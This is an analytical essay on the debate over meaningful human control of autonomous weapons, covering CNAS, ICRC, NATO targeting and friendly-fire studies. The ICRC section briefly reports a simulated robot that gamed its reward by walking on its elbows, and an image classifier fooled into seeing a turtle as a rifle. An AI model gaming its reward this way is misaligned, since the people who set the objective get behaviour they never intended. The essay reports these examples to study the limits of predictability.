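*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a companion paper from February, describes how a pilot fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. A computer identifies a possible target, usually from radar, and passes the information to the pilot, who has no image of the aircraft. The pilot decides whether to fire after considering the aircraft's altitude and speed, its response to an electronic query that distinguishes friend from foe, and the general situation. Some missiles lock on to the target before launch. Others fly to a point in space, switch on a seeker and attack whatever matches their parameters. The pilot has to time and aim the second kind so that only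 the intended aircraft are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. In the example, the pilot cannot recall the missile.

In a strike on a pre-planned target, commanders, lawyers and other staff choose a fixed target through a deliberate process that may take a long time. The pilot who carries out the mission did not select the target and relies on sensors to find it. Horowitz and Scharre argued that nobody in this chain needs the complete picture, provided that each person answers for their own decisions. The information can still go out of date. They noted that a cruise missile may fly for several hours, so the people who launch it rely on the nature of the target and a general understanding of how likely civilian casualties are there.

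Supervised defensive systems work like Phalanx in its automatic mode, though some defend vehicles or bases instead of ships. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system and watch it so that they can switch it off. Scharre and Horowitz listed Aegis and Patriot, two American air and missile defence systems, as well as the Dutch Goalkeeper and defences that armoured vehicles carry against rockets. They pointed out that the crew may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement but can stop later ones, and can physically reach the hardware if the software fails.

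The CNAS papers' claim about 30 countries grew stronger between February and April. In February, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that "employ or have in development" a system of this kind, and named exactly 30. In March, the claim was that at least 30 countries "possess" one, and in April, a CNAS briefing for diplomats said that over 30 "already operate" them. The February wording is the safest. The change hardly affects the argument, since such systems were clearly widespread, but it made the practice look a little more settled than the research had shown.

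Horowitz and Scharre did not grade their cases against one standard at a time, but their descriptions are detailed enough to do it.

| Standard | Missile beyond visual range | Pre-planned strike | Supervised defensive system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36: adequate information | Met, if the sensor data are good enough | Met by planners and pilot together, if the information is still current | Doubtful: the crew knows the surroundings but does not assess each target before the shot |
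| Article 36: positive action | Met: the pilot fires | Met: the pilot releases the weapon | Met only if activating the system counts as starting the attack |
| Article 36: accountability | Met: the pilot answers for the shot | Met, but spread over several people | Met in normal use, uncertain after a malfunction |
| ICRAC: full awareness and ability to react | Failed | Failed, unless someone watches the target until impact | Doubtful: the crew watches but may have no time to react |
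| ICRAC: time to deliberate | Failed, or nearly so: the pilot may have seconds | Met | Failed for each individual target |
| ICRAC: means to abort | Failed for a missile that nobody can recall | Depends on the weapon | Met, though perhaps only after a first wrong shot |

None of the cases clearly meets all three of ICRAC's conditions, but they fail different ones. Planners of a strike have plenty of time to think but may be unable to stop the weapon, while the crew of a defensive system can stop it but has no time to think. Armed forces seem to make up for a lack of one kind of control with more of another, which a list of minimum conditions does not allow. This supports Horowitz and Scharre's call for a flexible definition.

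Scharre and Horowitz's own evidence gives less support to their claim that it is not feasible to require that a weapon can be aborted or retargeted after launch. They wrote that the latest version of the American Tomahawk cruise missile has a communications link for retargeting in flight. Scharre had written in 2014 that many next-generation munitions include such a link, and that armed forces generally prefer one because it reduces the risk of hitting the wrong target. The requirement was unprecedented as a general rule and may be impossible to meet under jamming, but it was feasible for many new weapons.

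### Three problems and three components

Horowitz and Scharre wanted to know what problems meaningful human control was supposed to solve, and found three in the writings of its supporters.

Accountability was the most prominent issue. An autonomous weapon might obey the law when it works properly, but malfunction and hit the wrong target. People would have designed, tested and deployed it, but none of them would have chosen that target, and possibly nobody would be held responsible.

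Moral responsibility is separate from legal liability, because a person can be legally liable for a decision that nobody really made. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement as well as a legal one, so some supporters of human control want people to make it even if a machine could reach a lawful result.

Controllability is a safety issue. Armed forces do not normally want weapons they cannot control, but some may accept more risk than others, particularly if they fear falling behind a rival. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon could also attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it.

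To address these problems, Horowitz and Scharre proposed three essential components of meaningful human control:

1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have received proper training, so that people have effective control over its use.

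The first two components describe what Horowitz and Scharre thought their cases had in common. They are close to Article 36's list, but accountability is no longer a requirement. It is supposed to follow once people make informed decisions. The components also do not require a positive action to start each attack, so a decision to activate a defensive system can be enough. People must now have enough information to judge lawfulness. That standard is more useful than "adequate", although it will not settle much when lawyers disagree about what the law requires.

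Horowitz and Scharre drew the third component from different sources: UNIDIR's parameters and the design rules in the 2012 American directive, which they listed at some length. Under this component, a pilot can have control over a missile that nobody can call back after launch, because trained pilots know how it behaves and where its limits are, and can choose when to use it.

It is less clear that the components solve the accountability problem. The worry was about malfunctions, and testing and training make these rarer but do not establish who is accountable for the ones that still happen. Horowitz and Scharre conceded that ensuring accountability in different situations needed more research.

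In a footnote, Horowitz and Scharre cited the American Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots, as a real case of the accountability problem. Scharre had named operators' incomplete understanding of the system as a major factor. But the companion paper includes Patriot among supervised defensive systems, a category they presented as having meaningful human control and as having raised no significant questions for decades. A defender could reply that control over Patriot was meaningful in principle and that the training was at fault, a failure the third component should prevent. If so, a weapon's long service does not prove that people control it, and the primer should not have treated it as proof.

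The paper also says little about which autonomous weapons the components would exclude. Harpy, for example, is an Israeli munition that searches a wide area for enemy radars. Whoever launches it may make an informed, conscious decision, and may have trained on a well-tested weapon. Whether Harpy would be excluded then depends on the second component, because the operator does not know which radar it will strike. The operator may have enough information for a lawful attack if the area contains only military radars, but may not if there are civilian radars nearby. The components therefore seem to permit some uses of a fully autonomous weapon, so campaigners who expected meaningful human control to amount to a ban could not accept them without giving up part of what they wanted.

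The paper's cases do not include Harpy, although the companion paper identified it as apparently the only loitering munition in operation. The omission matters because the test's result depends on which existing weapons are included. Harpy was in service, but its rarity made it weak evidence of an accepted practice. In discussing why such weapons were rare, Scharre had described a comparable anti-ship missile that the US Navy had in the 1980s. Officers told him that it went out of service in the 1990s because nobody had properly worked out how to use it. A crew had to know roughly where the Soviet ships were to know where to fire it, and with that knowledge an ordinary homing missile would do.

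Horowitz and Scharre left open which level of command must exercise control, and added that control might also lie in the weapon's design. Article 36 had chosen the level of the individual attack. During the April 2015 discussions, it explained this choice more fully in *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015). It argued that autonomy can stretch the notion of an attack until the commander no longer knows enough to judge it. The user has less control when the weapon searches for longer or over a wider area, when its indicators for recognizing targets are broader, and when more people and objects in the surroundings match those indicators. On this reasoning, an attack has to be limited in space and time. The CNAS components contain no such limit, except to the extent that a commander needs one to judge lawfulness.

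### Compliance with the law or a new rule

Supporters of meaningful human control disagreed about its relation to IHL, and Horowitz and Scharre sorted them into two schools.

One school treats control as a means of complying with existing law. The same rules apply whether a soldier fires a rifle, an operator launches a missile from a drone, or a commander deploys a weapon that selects its own targets. In this view, meaningful human control is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can follow those rules. If a weapon can be shown to comply without a particular kind of control, this school has no reason to require that control.

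The other school, which Horowitz and Scharre called "maximalist", regards human control as a separate legal requirement, equal to distinction and proportionality. In their view, an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control would be illegal even if it broke no other rule. Some members of this school say the law has always implied this requirement, but nobody needed to spell it out as long as people had to use force directly.

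Horowitz and Scharre asked the second school what problem remains once a weapon satisfies distinction and proportionality, and summarised the answers as the three problems. There are also deeper concerns, which no improvement in a weapon's accuracy would answer. Article 36 had argued in 2013 that the law gets its authority from people who could break it and choose not to, so handing the judgement to a machine would change the law itself. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to delegates from Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), described life-and-death determinations as a power previously reserved for humans.

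Horowitz and Scharre said they took no side. But they wrote that meaningful human control should fundamentally help to ensure compliance with international law, and in their second component they measure information by lawfulness alone. Both points fit the compliance school better. In *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, their April briefing for diplomats, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) were more direct about one argument for a new rule, that death by machine violates human dignity. They replied that IHL gives combatants no right to a dignified death and that wars have not customarily offered one. This reply addresses only existing law, so someone who wants to change the law can accept it and still argue for a new rule.

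The disagreement has continued. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly use some weapons that select and engage targets without human input or oversight at the time. But in *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for meaningful human control of artificial intelligence by the US Defense Department.

### Can existing weapons set the standard?

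Testing a definition against weapons already in use cannot show that current practice is acceptable, because if people already have too little control over some of those weapons, a definition that fits them will set the standard too low.

Several participants in the debate had this worry. Article 36 warned in 2013 that anti-missile guns and sensor-fused weapons risked a "slippery slope" towards less human control unless governments specified what human control over them required. In *Meaningful Human Control*, Roff and Moyes raised as a matter for negotiation how far current practice should shape expectations for the future, given that human control over existing systems is already limited. The day before the April 2015 meeting opened, Mark Gubrud (2015) complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some people were pointing to existing weapons as proof that it was too late to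 act. He thought that if such weapons were already escaping human control, that was a reason to try harder to stop them.

At the meeting, Article 36 said that governments opposed to a prohibition often argue that their weapons are legal because they have them and nobody has banned them. Horowitz and Scharre made a slightly different argument, that a definition condemning accepted weapons would be impractical and uninformative. Their argument covered only weapons used without controversy. But somebody has to decide which weapons are controversial, and Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that by early 2015 campaigners had already raised concerns about advanced guided missiles.

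The best reply available to Horowitz and Scharre is that they wanted to find out what would change if machines selected the targets. For that they needed a description of how people control weapons now, even if current practice is open to criticism. In 2014 Scharre had described the approach as looking at existing weapons, saying what is different about an autonomous one, and explaining why the difference matters. Anyone who thinks a particular missile is unacceptable can still argue for banning it without making that objection part of the definition of human control.

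Horowitz and Scharre (2014), in *Are "precision-guided munitions" really "killer robots"?*, credited guided weapons with reducing civilian suffering compared with the previous generation of weapons. In the companion paper, Scharre and Horowitz argued that guidance had increased human control over warfare, because armed forces could hit a particular building where they had once bombed whole cities. A definition of human control that ruled out such weapons could therefore leave civilians worse off.

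This reply works well for guided missiles, which mostly help people hit the target they chose. It works less well for supervised defensive systems, where people have given up the choice of individual targets to gain speed. Those systems also protect lives, including civilian ones, but that benefit does not show that people control them.

The best evidence against using existing weapons as a standard came later. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examined automation and autonomy in 28 air defence systems, the field from which CNAS had taken its most autonomous examples. It also analysed well-known failures, including the downing of an Iran Air airliner, and cited a SIPRI estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems, a broader category than the one CNAS counted. In her summary of the study, Bode concluded that decades of developing, testing and using these systems had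 gradually diminished meaningful human control in specific situations, and that the systems set problematic precedents.

If this is right, the standard shifts over time, because a new weapon that passes the test by resembling an accepted one becomes accepted in turn and makes the next one easier to approve. Horowitz and Scharre offered no safeguard against this, although Scharre had warned that people could gradually cede decisions to machines without noticing. Examining existing weapons before using them as a baseline would partly address the problem. Article 36 asked governments to explain how they ensured control over current systems, partly so that others could evaluate what armed forces were already doing. Such scrutiny would keep the useful part of the CNAS method and drop the assumption that a lack of public controversy means enough control.

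Article 36 did not lower its requirements to fit current weapons. By April 2016, its list of key elements included timely human judgement and action and "a potential for timely intervention" (Article 36, 2016). This list was closer to ICRAC's third condition, and further from the CNAS components, than Article 36's 2013 list had been.

### From the working paper to the delegates

CNAS began addressing delegates almost a year before the paper came out. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2014) lists Scharre's May 2014 presentation under a title about whether existing systems showed a trend towards increasing autonomy. The research was part of a CNAS project on "ethical autonomy" funded by the MacArthur Foundation, a private American foundation.

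In November 2014, when the CCW's parties were deciding whether to continue their discussions, CNAS produced a two-page brief, *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*. In it, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) urged the parties to renew the mandate for 2015 and to look more closely at technical issues and terminology. They did not yet define meaningful human control, and wrote only that discussion was needed to understand what it entailed.

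The four-page primer for delegates followed on 7 April 2015, six days before the second meeting. It answered questions a newcomer might ask, such as whether autonomous weapons exist and whether they are illegal or predictable. Scharre and colleagues put the three components in a box, with a sentence on the problems they address and a reference to the longer paper. The box omitted the two schools and the open question about the level of control, so a diplomat who read only the box would have thought the definition more settled than Horowitz and Scharre did.

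The primer's main concern was strategic stability rather than meaningful human control. Its one specific recommendation was that states examine this issue, perhaps in a working group. Scharre and colleagues feared that autonomous systems might interact in unexpected ways during a crisis, as trading algorithms had done in May 2010, when the American stock market lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. They suggested "human circuit breakers", modelled on the mechanisms that now halt such trading.

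On 15 April, the third day of the Geneva meeting, CNAS presented a revised version of the three components in its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). Testing now had to take place "in a realistic operating environment", a condition that also appears in the American directive. More importantly, CNAS described the three as components of human control "in weapons today", whereas the working paper had offered them as a definition of the concept.

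CNAS also left it to states to consider whether the concept was useful or necessary and whether the CCW should adopt it. In the working paper, Horowitz and Scharre had likewise left open whether meaningful human control was the right concept. This neutrality made the components easier for opposed delegations to use, because governments that disliked the phrase could accept them as a description of what their forces already did, while its supporters could propose them as requirements.

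The CNAS statement said that the components described control over weapons "that are not autonomous", which does not fit the research behind it. The working paper had derived the components partly from supervised defensive systems, which the primer for delegates, published eight days earlier, classed as "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems". Without those systems, a person chooses the target in every remaining case, so the cases provide much less evidence about how people might control a weapon that chooses its own targets.

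CNAS returned to that kind of weapon in *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control*, a brief dated 7 April 2016. Scharre and Sayler (2016) explained that people would still program and launch a fully autonomous weapon, but that it could then select its own targets over a wide area within the parameters they had set.

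## The ICRC's expert meetings, 2014–2019: defining the weapon by its critical functions

Two years before that brief, the ICRC had already made target selection central to its definition of an autonomous weapon. From 26 to 28 March 2014, it brought officials from 21 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, to Geneva to talk with 13 independent experts. The ICRC (2014) published a summary on 9 May, four days before the CCW's first meeting on the subject opened. Its statement to that meeting on 13 May, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), gave delegates the highlights. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW 2014 Meeting of Experts on autonomous weapons* lists the summary among the meeting's documents, alongside the mandate and agenda.

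### Functions instead of intelligence

Participants at the March 2014 meeting used the word "autonomous" in two senses. One speaker contrasted automatic systems, which follow fixed rules, with autonomous ones, which decide if, when and how to carry out a task. In this sense, autonomy is a matter of sophistication, and the weapon to worry about is a future machine that makes complex decisions and adapts to its surroundings. No such weapon existed, and participants disagreed about whether engineers would ever build one, a question diplomats could hardly settle.

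Another speaker pointed out that a weapon does not have to be complex to be autonomous. Participants heard that it was already possible to build a weapon with full autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, if the user would accept a high rate of failures and accidents. A definition limited to intelligent machines would exclude this crude weapon, which is probably more dangerous to civilians than an intelligent one.

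For the meeting, the ICRC followed the second sense and defined an autonomous weapon as one that can independently select and attack targets, meaning that it has autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The American directive of 2012 already contained a similar definition, which a speaker presented at the meeting. But the directive has a separate category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which includes munitions that a person fires into an area to search for a type of target, such as tanks. The ICRC has no such category, and its later lists of weapons with some autonomy in the critical functions include munitions of this kind.

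The ICRC held a second meeting on 15 and 16 March 2016 in Versoix, near Geneva, with 20 states and 14 individual experts. By then it had reduced the critical functions to two, selecting and attacking. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), "select" covers searching for, detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting a target, and "attack" covers any use of force against it. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if it does both "without human intervention".

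The ICRC explained that this definition depends on the human's role rather than the degree of autonomy. It therefore covers weapons called "highly automated" as well as those called "fully autonomous", which all raise the same questions: whether the weapon can select and attack targets within the rules of IHL, whether it is ethically acceptable for a weapon to do this at all, and whether anyone is held responsible for a violation. The three speakers in the opening session agreed that there is no clear line between automated and autonomous weapons. One of them, Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, warned that words such as "learning" and "decisions" mean something completely different for machines than for people.

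### An old gun as an autonomous weapon

Goalkeeper, a Dutch 30 mm gun that defends ships, works much like Phalanx in its automatic mode. This doesn't require intelligence, because the software of air defence systems can be as simple as a rule to fire at any object moving within a certain range of speeds and on a certain course. Goalkeeper still performs both critical functions, so it is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, as a future robot that chose its targets with the most advanced software would be.

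The definition excludes even a sophisticated drone if its pilot picks the targets. It also excludes the "sentry" guns that some countries have developed to guard borders, because although the guns' sensors identify people, an operator has to authorize the shot. A software change could turn either into an autonomous weapon without altering its appearance.

Some participants in 2016 thought the definition was too broad, especially as a basis for regulation, because it included weapons that states regard as legal. One said that states would need a narrower definition before they could agree on rules. Another said that autonomy in particular functions does not necessarily make the whole weapon autonomous. The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not identify the speaker, and the report does not name them, so the objections may have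 come from officials or from independent experts.

Governments had a motive to object because many had such weapons in service. The French, British and Dutch definitions that UNIDIR compared in 2017 would probably all have excluded Goalkeeper.

The ICRC replied that it was not using the definition to develop norms or establish a prohibition. In a paper for the CCW a month later, the ICRC (2016) added that a broad definition lets people study real weapons and find out what makes some of them acceptable. This is a good reason to begin a study with a broad definition, but it does not remove the objectors' worry. Once Goalkeeper is in the category, any rule for the whole category has to permit it, and its owners would have to negotiate that permission in a forum that works by consensus. The ICRC also asked in the same paper what limits on autonomy the law requires, so the definition was always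 likely to determine which weapons those limits would cover. States were still arguing over the wording on critical functions in 2025.

The approach was popular among NGOs. ICRAC (2018) praised the ICRC's focus on critical functions and agreed with Estonia and Finland that complex definitions of autonomy were a step in the wrong direction.

The study of existing weapons produced useful detail. One speaker in Versoix described C-RAM, an American system that protects bases on land with technology similar to Phalanx. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and calculates zones in which the gun may fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves. The speaker said there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years.

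Weapons at sea were less reassuring. CAPTOR, an American mine tethered to the seabed, launches a torpedo when it detects a submarine that matches a stored acoustic signature. Nobody can communicate with the mine once it is in place, and some mines of this kind stay active until their batteries run out.

The ICRC concluded from such cases that people keep effective control over existing weapons mainly by limiting their tasks, their targets, and the area and time in which they operate, and by being able to switch them off. It expected weapons that search for targets over wide areas or adapt their own behaviour to weaken that control. Participants at Versoix did not settle whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon or only when the weapon uses force, which determines when a commander must judge proportionality.

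### What civilian robots could teach

The ICRC then turned to smaller round tables. One in August 2017 led to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). For another, on 7 and 8 June 2018, it invited 14 people to discuss how engineers keep control over civilian autonomous systems. Ten were academic researchers and one worked for the AI company DeepMind. The other three held diplomatic or UN posts, among them Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who was then chairing the GGE. The ICRC combined their discussion with further research in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, published in August 2019.

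The report's first lesson is that someone supervising an autonomous system needs to know what is going on, with enough time to step in and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. In practice one of these is often missing. The driver of a self-driving car may have no time to brake when the car fails to. A pilot who takes over from the autopilot without knowing the state of the aircraft can cause a catastrophe. People also tend to trust machines too much and to shift moral responsibility onto them. Weapons have the same problems, as the Patriot system's attacks on friendly aircraft had shown.

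An emergency stop does not always help. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that halts on a busy motorway may cause a crash. For a weapon, stopping normally means holding fire, which is safe for bystanders but may be fatal for a ship's crew with a missile approaching. The ICRC suggested designing autonomous weapons so that the operator always receives an alert and has enough time to intervene before an attack. This would work for a slow weapon that searches for tanks, but if applied strictly it would make Goalkeeper almost useless, because the crew activates its automatic mode when there is no time to consider each shot.

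The ICRC argued that standards for human control over weapons should be at least as stringent as civilian safety standards. An American standard for industrial robots requires an emergency stop that overrides all other controls, and barriers that keep people away from the machine. The robot must stop if someone enters the barred area while it is working autonomously. European and American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected during the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. California allowed tests of self-driving cars on public roads with a driver who could take over immediately.

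The comparison with factories is imperfect because a factory owner decides who may enter the robot's cage, while a commander can rarely keep civilians out of a town. A commander can choose to use a weapon on an empty stretch of sea, but a weapon that is safe enough there may be unacceptable in a town.

The ICRC also divided predictability in two, much as UNIDIR in 2014 had separated a weapon's actions from their results. In the narrow sense, it means knowing how a system works and carries out its task, and in the broad sense, knowing what will result from using it. An anti-personnel mine is highly predictable in the narrow sense because it explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but it is unpredictable in the broad sense because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The same is true of loitering munitions such as Harpy.

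The distinction between narrow and broad predictability is probably the most useful part of the report. A manufacturer can test for narrow predictability, at least in a simple weapon, but engineering cannot provide broad predictability, which has to come from limits on how commanders use the weapon.

Machine learning weakens narrow predictability as well. A conventional program follows rules that someone wrote, but a machine-learning system builds its own model from examples or from trial and error, and often nobody can explain how it reaches a result. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated six-legged robot for walking with as little foot contact with the ground as possible, and it flipped over and walked on its elbows. In another, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made an image classifier mistake a 3-D printed turtle for a rifle, the kind of mistake an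 enemy in war would constantly try to cause.

Testing can reduce these risks but cannot remove them, since no test covers every situation. It is also unclear what test result would be good enough. The ICRC asked what it means for safety if a car's software identifies a pedestrian with 94 per cent confidence, and whether 99.9 per cent would be enough. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, so the turtle example is weaker evidence now. The argument about testing has weakened less, because it depends more on the variety of situations in war than on the quality of the software.

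For weapons, the ICRC called supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate "absolute minimum requirements", but said even these would not guarantee control. It doubted that anyone could use autonomous weapons lawfully except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments, or that machine learning could ever lawfully control the critical functions. Current practice was mostly within these limits. A SIPRI survey had found 154 existing systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Almost all the autonomous weapons in use had a human supervising them in real time, and none attacked people without human authorization.

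The minimum requirement resembles ICRAC's demand for a means of aborting an attack, which Horowitz and Scharre had rejected as a rule for all weapons. The ICRC applied its requirement only to weapons that select their own targets. But some such weapons already in service seem not to meet it, including CAPTOR and the MU90, a torpedo that finds its target submarine without further guidance after launch. States that accepted the ICRC's minimum would have to give up these weapons or agree on exceptions, which gives some support to the participants who found the definition too broad for regulation.

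### *The Element of Human Control*

The ICRC had presented its proposal to governments before this report came out. On 20 November 2018 it submitted a working paper, *The Element of Human Control*, to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties, as Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* records. The paper names three elements of human control:

- human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon;
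- predictability and reliability;
- operational constraints on tasks, targets, the environment, time and space.

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a news release for the meeting, turned the elements into questions for states to answer: what level of supervision an autonomous weapon requires while operating, how predictable and reliable it has to be for its task and environment, and what other constraints are necessary, such as limits on its use in populated areas. The ICRC asked the parties to make these questions the focus of the GGE's next mandate.

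Most of this content was familiar. UNIDIR's eight parameters of 2014 already included predictability and limits on space, time and targets, but did not group them. The ICRC distinguished between what a person does during the operation, what people know about the weapon, and the limits they set beforehand. A delegation could use this list to propose a rule under each heading, but would still have to decide how strict the rule should be, because the ICRC asked for levels without specifying them. In June 2020 the ICRC and SIPRI (2020) published a joint report that worked out the practical details.

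The ICRC's own list had five considerations in April 2016. By August 2019, accountability for the weapon's functioning and accurate knowledge of the weapon and its context were no longer separate elements. Supervision also became more important. In 2016 the ICRC had described human intervention as a way to reduce the risk that an unpredictable weapon could pose, but by August 2019 it included intervention in the minimum.

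This is stricter than the CCW's protocol on mines, which accepts built-in limits where nobody can stay to supervise, because the ICRC wanted both supervision and limits. Its civilian evidence only partly supports this. The report shows that supervisors often fail and that limits make a system more predictable, which could equally be an argument for relying mainly on limits. The argument for still requiring supervision is that a person may notice something nobody foresaw when setting the limits, such as a civilian ship in an area that was empty an hour earlier.

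### Convener and advocate

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, written from the ICRC's point of view, links the ICRC's part in the talks to its humanitarian mandate. That mandate helps explain why governments with opposed aims accepted the ICRC's invitations, but it also gives the ICRC a reason to want restrictions. The ICRC called on states to set limits while it was still convening experts to discuss where those limits might lie, and in 2021 it asked for new binding rules.

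As the host, the ICRC circulated the background papers, made its own definition the basis for discussion, and wrote the summaries under its sole responsibility. Because the meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, outsiders cannot check the summaries against who said what. The ICRC appears to have been fair, since the 2016 report includes the objections to the ICRC's definition and a speaker's warning against a pre-emptive prohibition, and prints some of the presentations separately under their authors' names. Readers can use the 2014 and 2016 reports as a record of the range of opinion, but not of how many states held each view.

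The 2019 report is different because it mixes the discussion with the ICRC's research and conclusions, which, according to a note, do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. The "absolute minimum requirements" therefore cannot be treated as the verdict of 14 specialists. The three elements were also public nine months before the report that seems to support them. The round table had taken place by then and may have influenced the elements, but the ICRC wrote that civilian experience "reinforces and expands" some of its viewpoints. The technical findings are easier to rely on because most have references that anyone can check.

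In 2018 the GGE agreed that states must retain "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons. In March 2019 the ICRC told delegates that they agreed on retaining "human responsibility – or control". By adding "or control", the ICRC claimed more agreement than the states had reached, because a government can accept responsibility for everything its weapons do without promising that a person will control each attack.

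## Studies of targeting and the weapon's life cycle, 2018–2019: control before the trigger

Several studies from 2018 and 2019 described control over a weapon as shared among many people, as responsibility for an attack can be. Engineers exercise some control when they design the weapon, and testers when they find its limits. Planners and lawyers choose and clear a target, a commander approves the attack, and an operator launches the weapon and may supervise it. On this view, a rule that covers only the operator puts control in the wrong place, because the last person in the chain often has less information and less time than the people who prepared the attack.

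In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Merel Ekelhof, a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, worked this out for the way NATO chooses its targets. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs had commissioned her research. She studied NATO doctrine, attended targeting courses and wargames, and spoke to more than fifty practitioners, whom she does not name.

### One air strike, step by step

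Suppose NATO wants to disable an enemy airfield as part of a campaign against the enemy's air defences. NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which begin once the member states have decided to intervene.

| Phase | Work on the airfield | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cycle | The North Atlantic Council, in which the member states sit, sets political aims and limits | Whether to intervene, and whether air defences are a permitted type of target |
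| 1. Objectives | The joint force commander turns the political aims into military tasks | What the campaign has to achieve, and within what limits on civilian harm |
| 2. Target development | Analysts study the air defences as a system and check the intelligence on the airfield, and a board with legal and political advisers discusses it | Whether the airfield goes on the list of approved targets |
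| 3. Capabilities | Specialists look for a suitable weapon and estimate the damage to civilians and their property | Which weapon to recommend, and with what precautions |
| 4. Assignment | The commander considers the target and the proposed weapon together | Whether to give final approval, and who will carry out the attack |
| 5. Mission | The air component plans the flight in detail, and the crew finds and tracks the target | How to attack, and whether to release the weapon |
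| 6. Assessment | Analysts examine whether the attack worked and was lawful | Whether to change the goals or the tasks |

In practice the phases overlap, and work can return to an earlier phase. Still, nobody releases a weapon before the fifth phase, and by then several people have made decisions about this airfield. People would still make those decisions if the air component sent an autonomous weapon instead of a crewed aircraft.

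This is awkward for the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, under which the weapon selects the target. In the NATO process, people select the airfield in the second phase, before anyone has matched a weapon to it. Ekelhof concluded that states should discuss autonomous targeting rather than autonomous weapons.

Ekelhof's account is convincing for a fixed target that planners know about in advance, but many attacks have no such target. When a target is found too late for the full process, armed forces go through the same steps more quickly, and she left the special problems of these attacks for another time. She also left out weapons used in self-defence, such as Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome, because no elaborate process precedes their use. UNIDIR and CNAS had drawn much of their evidence from those weapons.

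Even a planned campaign may not stay planned for long. According to Ekelhof, NATO's members learned in the Balkans, in Libya and against Islamic State that they could run out of prepared targets within days or at most weeks. Proper analysis of an enemy's air defences can take many months and ought to begin in peacetime, but picking targets in a country with which one is not at war is politically delicate. The table therefore shows control at its best, and a large war would probably reduce it.

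The shortage of analysts also explains why armed forces want software in the early phases. One person would have needed 24 years without sleep to watch the drone footage of 2008, and analysts can process only 10 to 15 per cent of such material. The Pentagon's Project Maven set out to automate part of this work, beginning with video from the campaign against Islamic State. Ekelhof expected software to move on to analysing whole target systems, and perhaps to suggesting targets.

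Software can determine which footage an analyst sees and which people in it are labelled "combatant". No definition of an autonomous weapon covers this software because it doesn't fire anything, but a commander may approve a target without knowing what it left out. The life-cycle view can therefore be more demanding than a focus on the decision to fire, since anyone who counts target development as human control has to ask who controls it once software reviews most of the footage.

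### Six battlefield mistakes

Larry Lewis came to a similar view by studying accidents. CNA, an American research organisation that analyses military operations and is unrelated to CNAS, published his *Redefining Human Control* in March 2018. Lewis thought CCW delegates had come to treat a human decision at the trigger as a cure-all. In response, he described six incidents in which people made the wrong decision or accepted a machine's wrong decision without checking it.

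Three happened in Afghanistan:

- On 12 February 2010, American snipers shot a man who climbed out of a ditch with something in his hand that looked like a weapon. He was a local farmer.
- On 21 February 2010, in Uruzgan province, the crew of a Predator drone followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and described them to troops on the ground as a threat. Imagery analysts had reported children among the passengers, but the troops never heard this. Helicopters attacked and caused 23 civilian casualties.
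- On 15 May 2011, in Kunar province, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw figures digging on a ridge, one apparently with a weapon. They took them for men because none wore a headscarf. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, who were using their headscarves to carry it. The attack killed one girl and wounded four others.

The other three were attacks on friendly forces in Iraq in 2003:

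- On 23 March, at Nasiriyah, American pilots who believed that no friendly troops were north of a bridge attacked a company of Marines there. At least 10 Marines died from American fire during the incident.
- On 28 March, near Basra, American pilots noticed orange on some vehicles and asked whether it could be the panels that mark friendly forces. Their controller said there were no friendly forces nearby, so they decided the orange objects were rockets. They killed a British soldier and wounded four.
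- On 2 April, a Patriot battery misclassified a US Navy aircraft as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without examining the track, the system fired a few seconds later, and the pilot died.

These were not freak events. According to CNA, mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan.

Lewis used the Patriot case to show that many earlier decisions had contributed to the pilot's death. Planners had put the battery in that area without setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the plane as friendly, but its crew and the Patriot operators had not worked towards a common picture of the sky. Training had not taught the operators to compare their own data with what others knew. A better decision at any of these points might have saved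 the pilot.

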